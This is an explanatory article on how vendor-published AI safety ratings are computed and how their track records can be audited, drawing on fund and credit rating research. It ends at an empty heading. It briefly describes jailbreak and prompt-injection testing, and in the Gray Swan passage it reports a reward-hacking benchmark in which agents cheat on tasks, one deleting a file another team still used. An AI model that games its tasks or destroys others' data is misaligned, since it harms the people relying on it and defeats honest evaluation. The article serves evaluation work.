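# Verifying vendor-published safety ratings of AI models

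## What published safety ratings are and what it means to verify one

A safety rating of an AI model is a grade, rank or verbal level that expresses how readily the model misbehaves or helps someone who wants to do harm. Most ratings are based on a safety score, a number computed from the model's behaviour on a test. Corporate security teams consult ratings when deciding which models their engineers may use.

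The developer is the company that trained the rated model, and the rater is whoever produces and publishes the rating. A vendor is a company that publishes safety ratings and also sells AI models or products to test or protect them. One company can hold all three roles, as when a developer publishes safety results for a model it sells.

Verifying a rating means checking, without taking the rater's word for it, whether the rating should be believed. This involves several tasks, and it is easier to see why after following a score from the first prompt to the final rank.

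### From prompts to a rank

Work on a safety rating starts with a set of prompts or tasks. For example, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. An adversarial prompt is worded to get a model to do something it should refuse.

The rater then sends the prompts to the model and stores the answers. Settings greatly affect the results. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, compares xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. In conversations of several messages, attacks succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with reasoning on.

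Each model gives thousands of answers, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe, to decide which ones count as failures. Knight and colleagues gave each prompt its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. Scale Labs, which runs the test's leaderboard, uses a panel of judge models instead of a single one.

Evaluators usually summarize the labels as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should refuse. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and reported a rate of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5, which works out to 44 successful attacks.

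The last step is to convert the score into a grade and a place in a table. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* sets the cut-offs at 80 points out of 100 for an A, 65 for a B and 50 for a C, with a D for anything lower. Fourteen consecutive models in its table have a B, from GPT-5.5 at 76 to DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale at 65, which would have received a C with one point less.

### A worked example

Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, published enough of its method for a reader to redo the arithmetic. As its leaderboard page stood in July 2025, the company attacked each model in five areas: bias, harmful content, toxicity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and insecure code. The percentage of successful attacks in an area is the risk for that area, and the plain average of the five is the overall risk score. Enkrypt then mapped the risk score onto a scale from 5 (safe) to 0 (risky)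 and gave three points on that scale. A risk score of 0 earns a 5, a score of 25 earns a 3, and a score of 62.5 earns a 0. One straight line runs through all three:

rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score

Every 12.5 points of risk lowers the rating by one point, so a risk score of 25 gives 5 − 2 = 3, and 62.5 gives 5 − 5 = 0. An average of percentages could in principle reach 100, where the same formula would give −3, but Enkrypt's scale stops at 62.5.

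This example uses two invented models to show the effect of averaging. The weights in the second column are from a different Enkrypt figure, its OWASP score, named after a software-security organisation that lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models.

| Area | OWASP weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 17 | 5% | 25% |
| Harmful content | 10 | 15% | 25% |
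| Toxicity | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| CBRN | 10 | 80% | 25% |
| Insecure code | 18 | 15% | 25% |
| Risk score (plain average) | | 25 | 25 |
| Enkrypt rating | | 3 | 3 |
| OWASP score (weighted average) | | 21.6 | 25 |

Both models earn a 3, although four out of five CBRN attacks succeed against Model A. Model A even looks safer under the OWASP weights, which count bias and insecure code more heavily than CBRN. The models are the same in both comparisons, so their order depends on the choice of weights.

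### Who the raters are and what they sell

Developers rate the safety of models they themselves sell, and publish the ratings in system cards alongside a release. Most public data on model safety still comes from such in-house testing, according to iAfrica's summary of a December 2026 TechCrunch report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers reported on a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of tests, and that the wider community could not corroborate outside evaluators' pre-release findings either. In response, the Stanford team ran five public benchmarks on 24 models.

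Some security vendors that rate models also sell testing and protection. The security company F5 updates two rankings about once a month, and runs both on its own product, F5 AI Red-Team. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which insert an attacker's instructions into what the model reads. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers multi-step attacks on models that act as autonomous agents. A model can rank very differently on the two. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini ranked seventh on CASI and first on ARS.

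Cisco runs an LLM Security Leaderboard that covers single prompts and longer conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco's findings also feed its AI Defense product. Conley and Chang conclude that protection has to sit outside the model. Cisco sells such protection and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right. Smaller vendors also publish evaluations. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used a tool from Aymara AI, found significant differences between models, and concluded that the field needs tools like Aymara AI.

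RiskRubric also comes from corporate security. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025), chair of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety initiative, presented letter grades from A to F for more than 40 models. Each grade draws on six pillars: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The tests include more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones, but the transparency pillar depends on what the developer discloses about data, training and licence terms, so the grade reflects disclosure as well as the model's behaviour. The core grades are free to browse, and Sima announced full test data for enterprise users.

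The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context.

The index counts refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless requests of the same type. If refusals alone counted, a model that refused everything would come top, and it would be useless. Röttger and colleagues had gone after the same fault with an older test, XSTest. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which catalogues it, the test has 450 prompts, in which harmless questions that merely sound dangerous (how to kill a computer process, for instance) stand beside unsafe lookalikes. Artificial Analysis combines the two rates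 in a mean that gives refusals the larger weight. Read as an ordinary weighted average, that is

score = w × R + (1 − w) × C, with w above one half,

where R is the share of harmful requests refused and C the share of harmless requests answered. If w were two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67, and a model that got 90% right on both sides would score 90.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local machines without the separate safety classifiers that a hosting company might add. This is meant to simulate a motivated attacker, who would download the model and run it without those classifiers. The method represents that attacker well, but a bank that runs an open-weight model with good classifiers should expect fewer failures than the index suggests. The index also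 compares open-weight models on their own with proprietary models tested together with any safeguards in the developer's service.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on the same day, offers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

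The tracker's percentages do not all measure the same thing. Gray Swan gives the chemical and biological results as the chance of a break in one attempt, whereas the prompt-injection figures that iAfrica relays, such as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, are the chance of a break within 15 attacks. If attempts were independent, a 2.3% chance per attempt would become about 29% over 15 attempts.

Gray Swan sells adversarial testing and runtime protection. In a May funding announcement, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users and counted 11 recent system cards that cite its work. Gray Swan (2026) stated that it pays for the tracker's public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. NVIDIA, whose models Gray Swan rates, helped develop 12 of the benchmarks.

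Non-profits also publish safety ratings, but they may rate something different from what vendors rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, not models. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policy. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with 2.28, 0.02 short of the boundary. Benchmark results make up only a few of the indicators, so a company's grade is not a grade of its latest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks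 models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards.

### Four questions for a check

Verifying a safety rating can mean checking whether the score can be reproduced, whether it holds on new tests, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, or whether it predicts what happens in use. Confirming one of these implies little about the others, since a flawed test can give the same misleading score every time.

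Reproducing a safety score means running the same prompts on the same model, with the same settings and the same judge, and getting the same score, allowing for chance variation. The checker needs access to all of these. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the individual responses of 81 models to all 450 XSTest prompts as released, so an outsider can at least recalculate the averages. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

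**Does the rating hold on new tests?** Out-of-sample testing uses data that played no part in making the rating, usually because the data arose later. A model that resists one collection of attacks may fail against the next. F5's tables suggest how much a score can depend on the collection. All seven models in both the May and June 2026 CASI top tens lost points between the two months, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lost nearly 18. All six models in both the July and August top tens gained points. Models from rival companies are unlikely to get worse together one month and better together two months later, so a change in the test is the more plausible cause. If so, a CASI score reflects a particular month's attacks as well as the model.

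A rating has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Conley and Chang's single-prompt attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, and their attacks in longer conversations succeeded 24.68% of the time. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro were 18.10% and 73.35%, while Amazon's Nova Lite did much better in the conversations than on single prompts. A rater could report either rate as "resistance to attack", and the choice would change the ranking.

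To check whether a rating predicts what happens in use, the checker needs the ground truth, the actual state of affairs that the rating claims to describe or predict. For a bond rating, that is whether the borrower paid. For a safety rating, it would be how often the model does harm, or helps someone do it, across all its real users, and nobody observes that in full. Checkers often have to use a proxy outcome instead, an observable event such as a reported incident. The rated model may also differ from the one in use. Conley and Chang warn that they measured base models, without the system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and content filters of a finished product.

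One successful forecast would prove little, so a rater should be judged on its track record, the full series of its past ratings compared with what happened afterwards. This comparison requires a point-in-time record, which is a copy of the ratings exactly as the rater published them on a given date. F5 Labs shows monthly tables back to October 2025, but its CASI table for February 2026 contains the same ten models as its April table, with the same scores to the second decimal place. A later table has probably replaced the original, so anyone who used that page to test F5's February ratings against later events would be testing the wrong ratings.

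## How a rating's track record is tested on later outcomes

Researchers have tested mutual fund and bond ratings against later outcomes for decades. These ratings have long histories and fairly clear outcomes (returns for funds, missed payments for bonds). The same procedure works for AI safety ratings, and the earlier tests give some idea of what to expect from a good rating.

### The audit procedure

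The auditor starts from a record of the ratings as they stood at the time and does not recalculate them with today's method, because raters change their methods. Morningstar, a research firm that gives mutual funds one to five stars, moved international stock funds into their own comparison group in November 1996. *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings* (Morey, 2000) describes one such fund that had three stars in October 1996 and five in January 1997.

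The rating must also have been available to users before the outcome period began. Morningstar usually publishes its star ratings three business days after the end of the month. In *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* (2016), Morningstar researchers Ptak, Davidson and colleagues therefore left a gap of about a month between each rating and the returns they tested it on.

Next, the auditor writes down the outcome and the time horizon before looking at any results. For an AI model, the outcome might be a serious incident within 12 months, in which case the auditor would also define "serious" and name the source of incident reports. An auditor who chooses the outcome and horizon afterwards could try many combinations and pick one that flatters the rating. With three outcomes and four horizons, the auditor could run 12 tests. If the tests were independent, a rating with no predictive value would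 have a 46% chance of passing at least one at the usual 5% threshold.

The auditor then follows every item that had a rating on the starting date, including those that later disappeared, since leaving them out causes survivorship bias. The auditor may have to guess at the missing results. When a fund in their data closed or merged, Morey and his co-author filled in its remaining months with the average return of other funds of the same style.

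The auditor then scores the ratings and compares the result with that of a naive forecast, which anyone could have made without the ratings. Such a forecast might give every model the same risk or, for investment funds, rank them by fees. In 2014, Advisor Perspectives, a publication for financial advisers, used fees to test a separate set of Morningstar ratings, its analysts' medals. The funds with the lowest fees did better than the gold-medal funds, but the test did not cover a full market cycle, and Advisor Perspectives called it inconclusive.

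Finally, the auditor states how likely luck alone was to produce a result this good. This step may be the hardest for ratings of AI models to pass.

### Concordance and the accuracy ratio

Concordance measures whether a rating puts items in the right order. The auditor forms every possible pair of one item that had the bad outcome and one that did not. The rating orders a pair correctly if it gave the worse rating to the item that had the bad outcome. A tie counts as half:

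concordance = (correct pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Coin flips would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ties are common with letter grades: the fourteen models that share a B in EuroSafeAI's table all tie with one another. The accuracy ratio puts the same information on a scale where 0 means no better than chance:

accuracy ratio = 2 × concordance − 1

Suppose a rater ranked ten models in January, and three of them had a serious incident by the end of December.

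| Rank (1 = safest) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Three models with an incident and seven without make 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The model in tenth place ranks below all seven incident-free models, which gives 7 correct pairs. The model in eighth place ranks below six of them, and the model in fifth place below four. That makes 17 correct pairs in all:

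concordance = 17 / 21 ≈ 0.81

accuracy ratio = 2 × 17/21 − 1 ≈ 0.62

The rating's apparent success could be due to chance. Three incidents can fall on ten models in 120 different ways, all equally likely if the ranking had nothing to do with risk. One arrangement produces no wrong pairs, one produces one, two produce two, three produce three and four produce four. So 11 of the 120 arrangements have four or fewer wrong pairs and do at least as well as this rating, a probability of about 0.09. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the audit has not shown that the rating works, though it has not shown that the rating is useless either.

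The rating would have needed to order at least 19 of the 21 pairs correctly for a random ranking to have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. If only one of the ten models had had an incident, no rating could have met that threshold, because a random ranking would put that model last one time in ten.

Rating more models helps little if the number of incidents stays the same. With three incidents among a thousand models and the same concordance of 0.81, the probability that a rating would do as well by chance would still be about 0.03. With 30 incidents among 100 models, it would be less than one in a million. An audit therefore needs a reasonable number of incidents.

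A single event can also change concordance substantially when incidents are few. If the top-ranked model had had an incident too, concordance would have dropped from 0.81 to 14/24, or 0.58.

Real audits of AI models would probably be less certain than this arithmetic suggests, since it treats the models as independent. Models from one developer share training methods, and one new attack may work on several of them. Three incidents with the same cause may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

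### The Brier score and calibration

Concordance depends only on order. A rater that puts the risk of two models at 1% and 2% gets the same concordance as one that puts them at 10% and 90%. If the ratings come with probabilities, the auditor can test the probabilities themselves with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of models, pᵢ is the forecast probability of an incident for model i, and oᵢ is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

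Suppose the rater in the example had given the five safest models a 10% chance of an incident and the other five a 50% chance. One of the five safest had an incident, which adds 0.9² = 0.81, and the other four add 0.1² = 0.01 each. The five riskier models add 0.5² = 0.25 each, whether or not they had an incident. The total is 0.81 + 0.04 + 1.25 = 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21.

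A naive forecast of 30% for every model scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10, which is also 0.21. The rater's probabilities were no better than this forecast, even though the ranking had a concordance of 0.81. The comparison is slightly unfair to the rater, because nobody knew in January that the incident rate would be 30%. A forecast based on the rate in earlier years would be fairer.

Calibration by grade helps to locate the problem. The auditor groups the models by grade and compares the forecast rate with the observed rate:

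| Grade | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Five safest models | 10% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Five riskiest models | 50% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The forecasts were too far apart, but neither gap means much because each grade has only five models, so one incident more or less changes the observed rate by 20 percentage points.

An uninformative forecast can also get a good Brier score when the bad outcome is rare. If one model in 100 has an incident, a forecast of zero risk for every model scores 0.01 but misses the model that has the incident. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a naive forecast.

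### Morningstar's fund stars

Morningstar ranks funds by past returns, adjusted for risk and sales charges. The top 10% get five stars, the next 22.5% get four, the middle 35% get three, the next 22.5% get two and the bottom 10% get one. The company describes the stars as a record of past performance, but many investors use them to choose funds.

Blake and Morey (2000), in *Morningstar Ratings and Mutual Fund Performance*, tested whether Morningstar's star ratings predicted funds' later performance. In one part of the study, they followed 635 diversified US stock funds that had a rating in January 1993 and were open to new investors, for up to five years. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average monthly return above that of Treasury bills divided by the standard deviation of its monthly returns. A higher ratio means more return for the same amount of risk.

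They also built a rival rating to serve as a simple benchmark. They ranked the same funds by their Sharpe ratios for 1990–1992 and gave out the same number of stars as Morningstar had. These are the average Sharpe ratios for 1993–1997:

| | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funds | 54 | 203 | 282 | 89 | 7 |
| Morningstar's stars | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
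| Rival stars | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 | −0.01 |

Blake and Morey found that Morningstar's stars could have helped an investor avoid poor funds, but not pick the best ones. Funds with five stars did no better than funds with three, and the small differences among the top three grades were not statistically significant. Funds with one or two stars did significantly worse, although there were only seven one-star funds. The pattern was much the same with other starting years, fund styles and time horizons.

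The rival rating did worse than Morningstar's, but it used only three years of data, while Morningstar uses up to ten. Blake and Morey recalculated the rival rating using ten years of data for the 269 funds that were at least that old. Over the next five years, the rival's five-star funds had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for Morningstar's. Much of Morningstar's apparent advantage came from using a longer history, which investors could have done themselves in a spreadsheet.

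Morningstar changed its method in 2002 and began comparing funds within much narrower categories, so the older results may not apply to the newer star ratings. Ptak and colleagues tested the ratings from January 2003 to December 2015. Their worldwide sample grew from 7,669 funds to about 44,000 and included funds that later closed.

For each month, they regressed the following month's returns on the number of stars, adjusting for fees and, for stock funds, for exposure to the market as a whole, small companies, cheap shares and shares with recent gains. They then averaged the monthly results. Five-star stock funds earned 0.55 percentage points a year more than three-star funds, and one-star funds earned 0.48 points less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, with t-statistics of 1.75 and −1.18 against a usual threshold of about 2. The evidence was stronger for bond and balanced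 funds, where the t-statistics for the five-star grade were both above 3.

Ptak and colleagues also simply followed the funds in each grade, without adjusting for risk or fees. Their average total returns for stock funds were as follows:

| | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three years | 27.74% | 27.28% | 26.18% | 25.74% | 25.78% |
| After five years | 35.17% | 35.43% | 33.92% | 33.36% | 33.86% |

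The study describes a weak but consistent pattern in which funds with higher ratings did better over every period, but its own figures do not quite fit. After five years, the four-star funds were ahead of the five-star funds, and the one-star funds were ahead of the two-star funds.

The sample is also limited because thirteen years contain fewer than three separate five-year periods. Its thousands of funds cannot make up for this, since they rise and fall with the same markets.

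### The 2017 dispute

Grind, McGinty and Krouse (2017) argued in "The Morningstar Mirage", published in the Wall Street Journal in October 2017, that Morningstar's star ratings were a poor guide to funds' future performance. Using data that Morningstar's researchers had compiled for them, they examined some three million monthly records going back to 2003 and checked what rating each fund earned for its performance over the next three, five and ten years.

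Of the funds with five stars, 12% did well enough over the next five years to earn five stars for that period, and 10% did badly enough to earn one. Among US stock funds, only 10% of those with five stars earned five stars over the next three years, 7% over five years and 6% over ten. In each period, they were more likely to earn one star than five.

Morningstar's managers replied that the Journal's figures supported the ratings. Phillips (2017), in *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog*, pointed out that Morningstar gives five stars to 10% of funds, so a fund picked at random has a 10% chance of earning them. According to the Journal's chart, 14% of five-star funds earned five stars over the next ten years, which is 40% better than chance. Kunal Kapoor, Morningstar's chief executive, stressed that funds in each grade had gone on to do better than those in the grade below.

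The ten-year averages in Financial Advisor's *Morningstar Responds To Paper's Scathing Criticism Of Its Fund Ratings* show how both sides could cite similar data:

| Stars at the start | Average rating over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 |

Morningstar emphasised that funds with higher initial ratings still ranked above those with lower ones on average. The Journal focused on the top grade not lasting, as the gap between five-star and one-star funds shrank from four stars to 1.1. Both findings can hold because a rating can predict which group will do better on average without predicting which funds will stay at the top.

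Some of the shrinkage was inevitable. A five-star fund cannot rise to six stars, as Phillips noted, and a fund that reaches the top partly through luck will tend to fall back later. The Journal's 12% therefore means little without a naive forecast to compare it with, and Phillips was right to ask for one.

His 10% figure is a rough baseline. As he suggested, some of the later five-star ratings went to funds that did not exist at the start, which leaves fewer for the older funds. A better baseline would be the share of all funds rated on the starting date, regardless of their initial rating, that later earned five stars. Among US stock funds, 7% of those with five stars kept them over five years, which is below even the 10% baseline. Indexology Blog's *Getting What You Pay For* (2017) noted that Morningstar's own analysis had also found the ratings less predictive for US stock funds.

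The two sides also disagreed about which outcome to measure. The Journal used later star ratings to judge the analysts' medals too, and found that gold-medal funds averaged 3.4 stars over the next five years, silver 3.3 and bronze 3.0. Ptak, quoted in Financial Advisor, objected that the stars reflect sales charges, which the analysts do not consider. He had urged the reporters to use a measure of risk-adjusted return instead. Agreeing on the outcome beforehand would have avoided this part of the dispute.

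In 2009, Advisor Perspectives used a test closer to concordance, which measured how often a fund later did better than a fund with one star fewer. The average across five types of fund was 50.6%, equivalent to an accuracy ratio of about 0.01. The test compared only neighbouring grades, so the ratings might do better at separating five-star funds from one-star funds.

The averages of large groups can be in the right order even when the higher-graded member of a pair does better only slightly more than half the time. If returns follow a bell curve, a concordance of 50.6% means that the average returns of neighbouring grades differ by only about 2% of the standard deviation across funds. That gap may help an investor who buys hundreds of funds, but for a company choosing between two AI models, concordance is a better guide than the average results of each grade.

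### Credit ratings

Credit ratings have performed much better than fund stars in this kind of test. Each year S&P, one of the large rating agencies, takes its company ratings as they stood on 1 January and counts the defaults by the end of December. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the results for 1981–2024:

| Grade on 1 January | Average one-year default rate | Worst year |
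|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 49.46% |

Average default rates rise with each step down the rating scale, and no company rated AAA on 1 January defaulted within the year in any of the 44 years. In single years, a lower rating sometimes has a lower default rate than a higher one. In 2019, for example, 0.11% of BBB companies defaulted and no BB companies did. Other agencies also report higher default rates for lower ratings. KBRA (2026) found that over ten years, issuers rated below investment grade defaulted at nearly 18 times the rate of investment-grade issuers, which are those rated BBB− or higher.

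S&P publishes the accuracy ratio as the "Gini ratio". Its long-run average is 82.9% at a one-year horizon, which corresponds to a concordance of 0.91, and 69.2% at seven years, a concordance of 0.85. The decline is steeper for financial companies, from 80.4% to 59.7%. S&P expects the ratio to fall over longer horizons because highly rated companies have more time to run into financial trouble.

S&P also has far more outcomes to count than an AI auditor would. Its 2024 sample had roughly 6,800 companies, 130 of which defaulted.

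The one-year figure is high partly because the trouble is often visible by then. Of those 130 companies, 97 were already in the lowest category, CCC/C, on 1 January. By the time of default, 91.7% were rated CCC+ or below. An auditor who used the last rating before each default would give S&P credit for downgrades that came too late to help many investors, so the audit has to set the rating date first.

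S&P's ratings are not calibrated to a fixed probability of default. The default rate for B-rated companies was 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, more than 40 times as high. An investor who used the long-run average of 2.93% as a forecast would have greatly overestimated defaults in 2007 and greatly underestimated them in 2009. S&P presents its ratings as a ranking of default risk, and that ranking held up reasonably well through the financial crisis.

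S&P produced all these figures itself, although US disclosure rules on rating histories let outsiders check them to some extent. It also decides what counts as a default. Its definition includes distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its lenders materially less than it promised. These made up 59.3% of defaults in 2024, so excluding them would have cut that year's count by more than half.

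The default rates also count every company once, whatever its size. Lehman Brothers, with $144 billion of debt, counted as one default in 2008, just as a small manufacturer would. An audit of AI ratings that counted models this way would give a model with a hundred million users the same weight as one with a thousand.

The same grade can also carry very different risks in different markets. According to S&P Global, 0.34% of AAA-rated companies have defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA-rated structured finance issues, which are securities backed by pools of loans or other assets. An auditor who combined the two groups would get a default rate that was wrong for both. AI raters that give the same letter grades to chatbots and autonomous agents should expect auditors to test the grades for each group separately.

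## Survivorship bias and other gaps in the record

S&P's figures still count a company after it defaults, but a mutual fund that closes may vanish from a database. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, gives the example of Morningstar's OnDisc, which held returns back to January 1976 but only for funds that still existed when the data ended. Any test of a rating on OnDisc would therefore have had survivorship bias.

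### How missing funds distort a comparison

Closed funds have usually done worse than the rest, so leaving them out makes the average fund look better than it was. The effect on a rating is less predictable. Suppose a rater gives 100 funds a top rating and 100 a low one. The table shows two invented outcomes:

| | Case A, top-rated | Case A, low-rated | Case B, top-rated | Case B, low-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
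| Funds that closed | 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Return of closed funds | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Return of survivors | 8% | 8% | 8% | 6.2% |
| Return of all 100 funds | 7.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.58% |

In Case A, an auditor who saw only the surviving funds would conclude that the rating was worthless, since both grades earned 8%. In the full record, the top-rated funds earned (90 × 8 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 7.4% and the low-rated funds earned (60 × 8 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 5.6%. The rating was a useful predictor of which funds would close.

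Case B has the opposite problem. The top-rated surviving funds outperform the low-rated ones by 1.8 percentage points, but the difference almost disappears once the auditor includes the closed funds.

The size of the error in each grade is:

overstatement = share of funds closed × (survivors' return − closed funds' return)

In Case A, survivorship bias shifts the top grade by 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 points and the low grade by 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 points, so the gap shrinks by 1.8 points. In Case B, it shifts the top grade by 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 points and the low grade by 0.10 × 6.2 = 0.62 points, so the gap grows by about 1.8 points. An auditor who has only the survivors cannot tell which case applies.

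### The size of the bias in fund data

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) used monthly returns for 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared by the end of that period. Those 725 had trailed the survivors by about four percentage points a year. Only 3.6% of funds disappeared in an average year, so omitting them overstated average returns by just 0.07 points in one-year samples. In samples longer than 15 years, omitting them overstated returns by about one point a year.

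The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years. Carhart's draft uses the example of a fund that has to earn enough over every two-year period to stay open. If the fund lasts three years, its second year has counted in two tests, once with the first year and once with the third, so that year is especially likely to have been good. Longer samples contain more of these middle years.

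In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) followed funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Carhart puts their estimates of the bias at between zero and two percentage points a year, depending on the model used to measure performance. More recently, *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund company Dimensional, puts the bias at 0.60 percentage points a year for the median active US stock fund between 1991 and 2020.

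These errors are large compared with the differences in performance between rating grades. Ptak and colleagues found that five-star stock funds beat three-star funds by only 0.55 points a year. A half-point difference in survivorship bias between the two grades could almost hide that gap or almost double it.

Missing funds can also make past returns look predictive when they are not. This matters for star ratings, which rank funds by past returns. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) gives numerical examples in which the effect was strong enough to explain the evidence for predictability available at the time.

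In *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) repeated this simulation with 600 imaginary funds of equal skill but different levels of risk. They removed the worst 10% each year for four years, which left 393. When they split the survivors into a better and a worse half, the better half tended to do better again the next year. The unlucky risky funds had dropped out, so the risky funds that remained had been lucky throughout. A good result in one year was a sign that a fund was risky, and a risky survivor was likely to have had other good years.

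Splitting the survivors into eight groups revealed the illusion, because the worst group also contained many risky funds and so did better the next year than the groups just above it. In real fund data, by contrast, later returns rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and colleagues took this as evidence that fund performance does persist in the short run.

Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, also doubted that survivorship could explain the earlier findings. In their simulations, removing funds after one bad year created some false persistence, but never as much as studies of real funds had found. When survival depended on several years of returns, the bias reversed, and past winners appeared to become losers. Carhart and colleagues likewise found weaker evidence of persistence among real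 funds when they used data on survivors alone.

Morningstar tested its own star ratings from mid-2002 to mid-2009 and found consistent predictive power across all asset classes. In ThinkAdvisor's *When You Wish Upon a Star* (2010), Robert Huebscher, the founder of Advisor Perspectives, objected that the study did not correct for survivorship bias and that seven years was long enough for the distortion to become serious. He was right that this made the result unreliable, but the error may not have favoured Morningstar. If one-star funds closed more often than five-star funds, as seems likely, leaving out the closed funds would have made the stars look less predictive, as in Case A. Blake and Morey found the stars useful mainly as a warning against poor funds, which are the funds most likely to be missing.

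Correcting for survivorship bias can also go too far. The Investment Adviser Association's *Rethinking Survivorship* (2021) argues that treating every fund closure as evidence of poor skill is unfair to managers, because funds also close through bad luck or for reasons unrelated to performance. The association has an interest in defending managers, but its point also applies to AI, where developers often retire a model simply because they have a newer one. An auditor should keep the retired model in the data, with its record until retirement, and not count the retirement as an incident.

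### Backfill and look-ahead bias

Hedge funds report to commercial databases voluntarily, as Liang (2010) explains in *Hedge Funds*. A manager can wait for good results before joining, then supply the fund's earlier returns. This causes backfill bias, because the database gains the successful fund's history but not the histories of funds that never joined.

Suppose ten new hedge funds open, and in their first year five earn 12% and five earn nothing. If only the five that earned 12% join a database and supply their history, the database shows an average of 12% for that year, when the true average was 6%. The auditor should ignore all returns from before the date a fund joined. Adding closed funds would not solve the problem, because the five missing funds may still be open.

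Mutual fund managers can create a similar bias by running several funds for a closed group of investors and opening only those with excellent records to the public, as Hendricks and colleagues describe. An AI leaderboard would have the same problem if developers submitted models only after good private results and the vendor then filled in scores for earlier months.

Look-ahead bias arises when an audit depends on something that nobody could have known on the rating date. Carhart and colleagues use the term for studies that include only funds that survived for some minimum period. For example, an auditor of AI models who required 12 months of incident reports would exclude a model that its developer withdrew after three months because of a serious incident.

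One solution is to count incidents per month of service. A model with one incident in three months has a rate of 0.33 a month, and a model with two incidents in 12 months has a rate of 0.17. The rate based on three months is less certain, but the audit still includes that model.

Using later versions of old ratings also causes look-ahead bias. Suppose a new attack causes an incident in June. The rater adds the attack to its test in July and recalculates its January scores. The model that had the incident will then have a poor January score, and the rating will appear to have predicted the incident even though the incident contributed to the revised score.

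### Ratings rewritten afterwards

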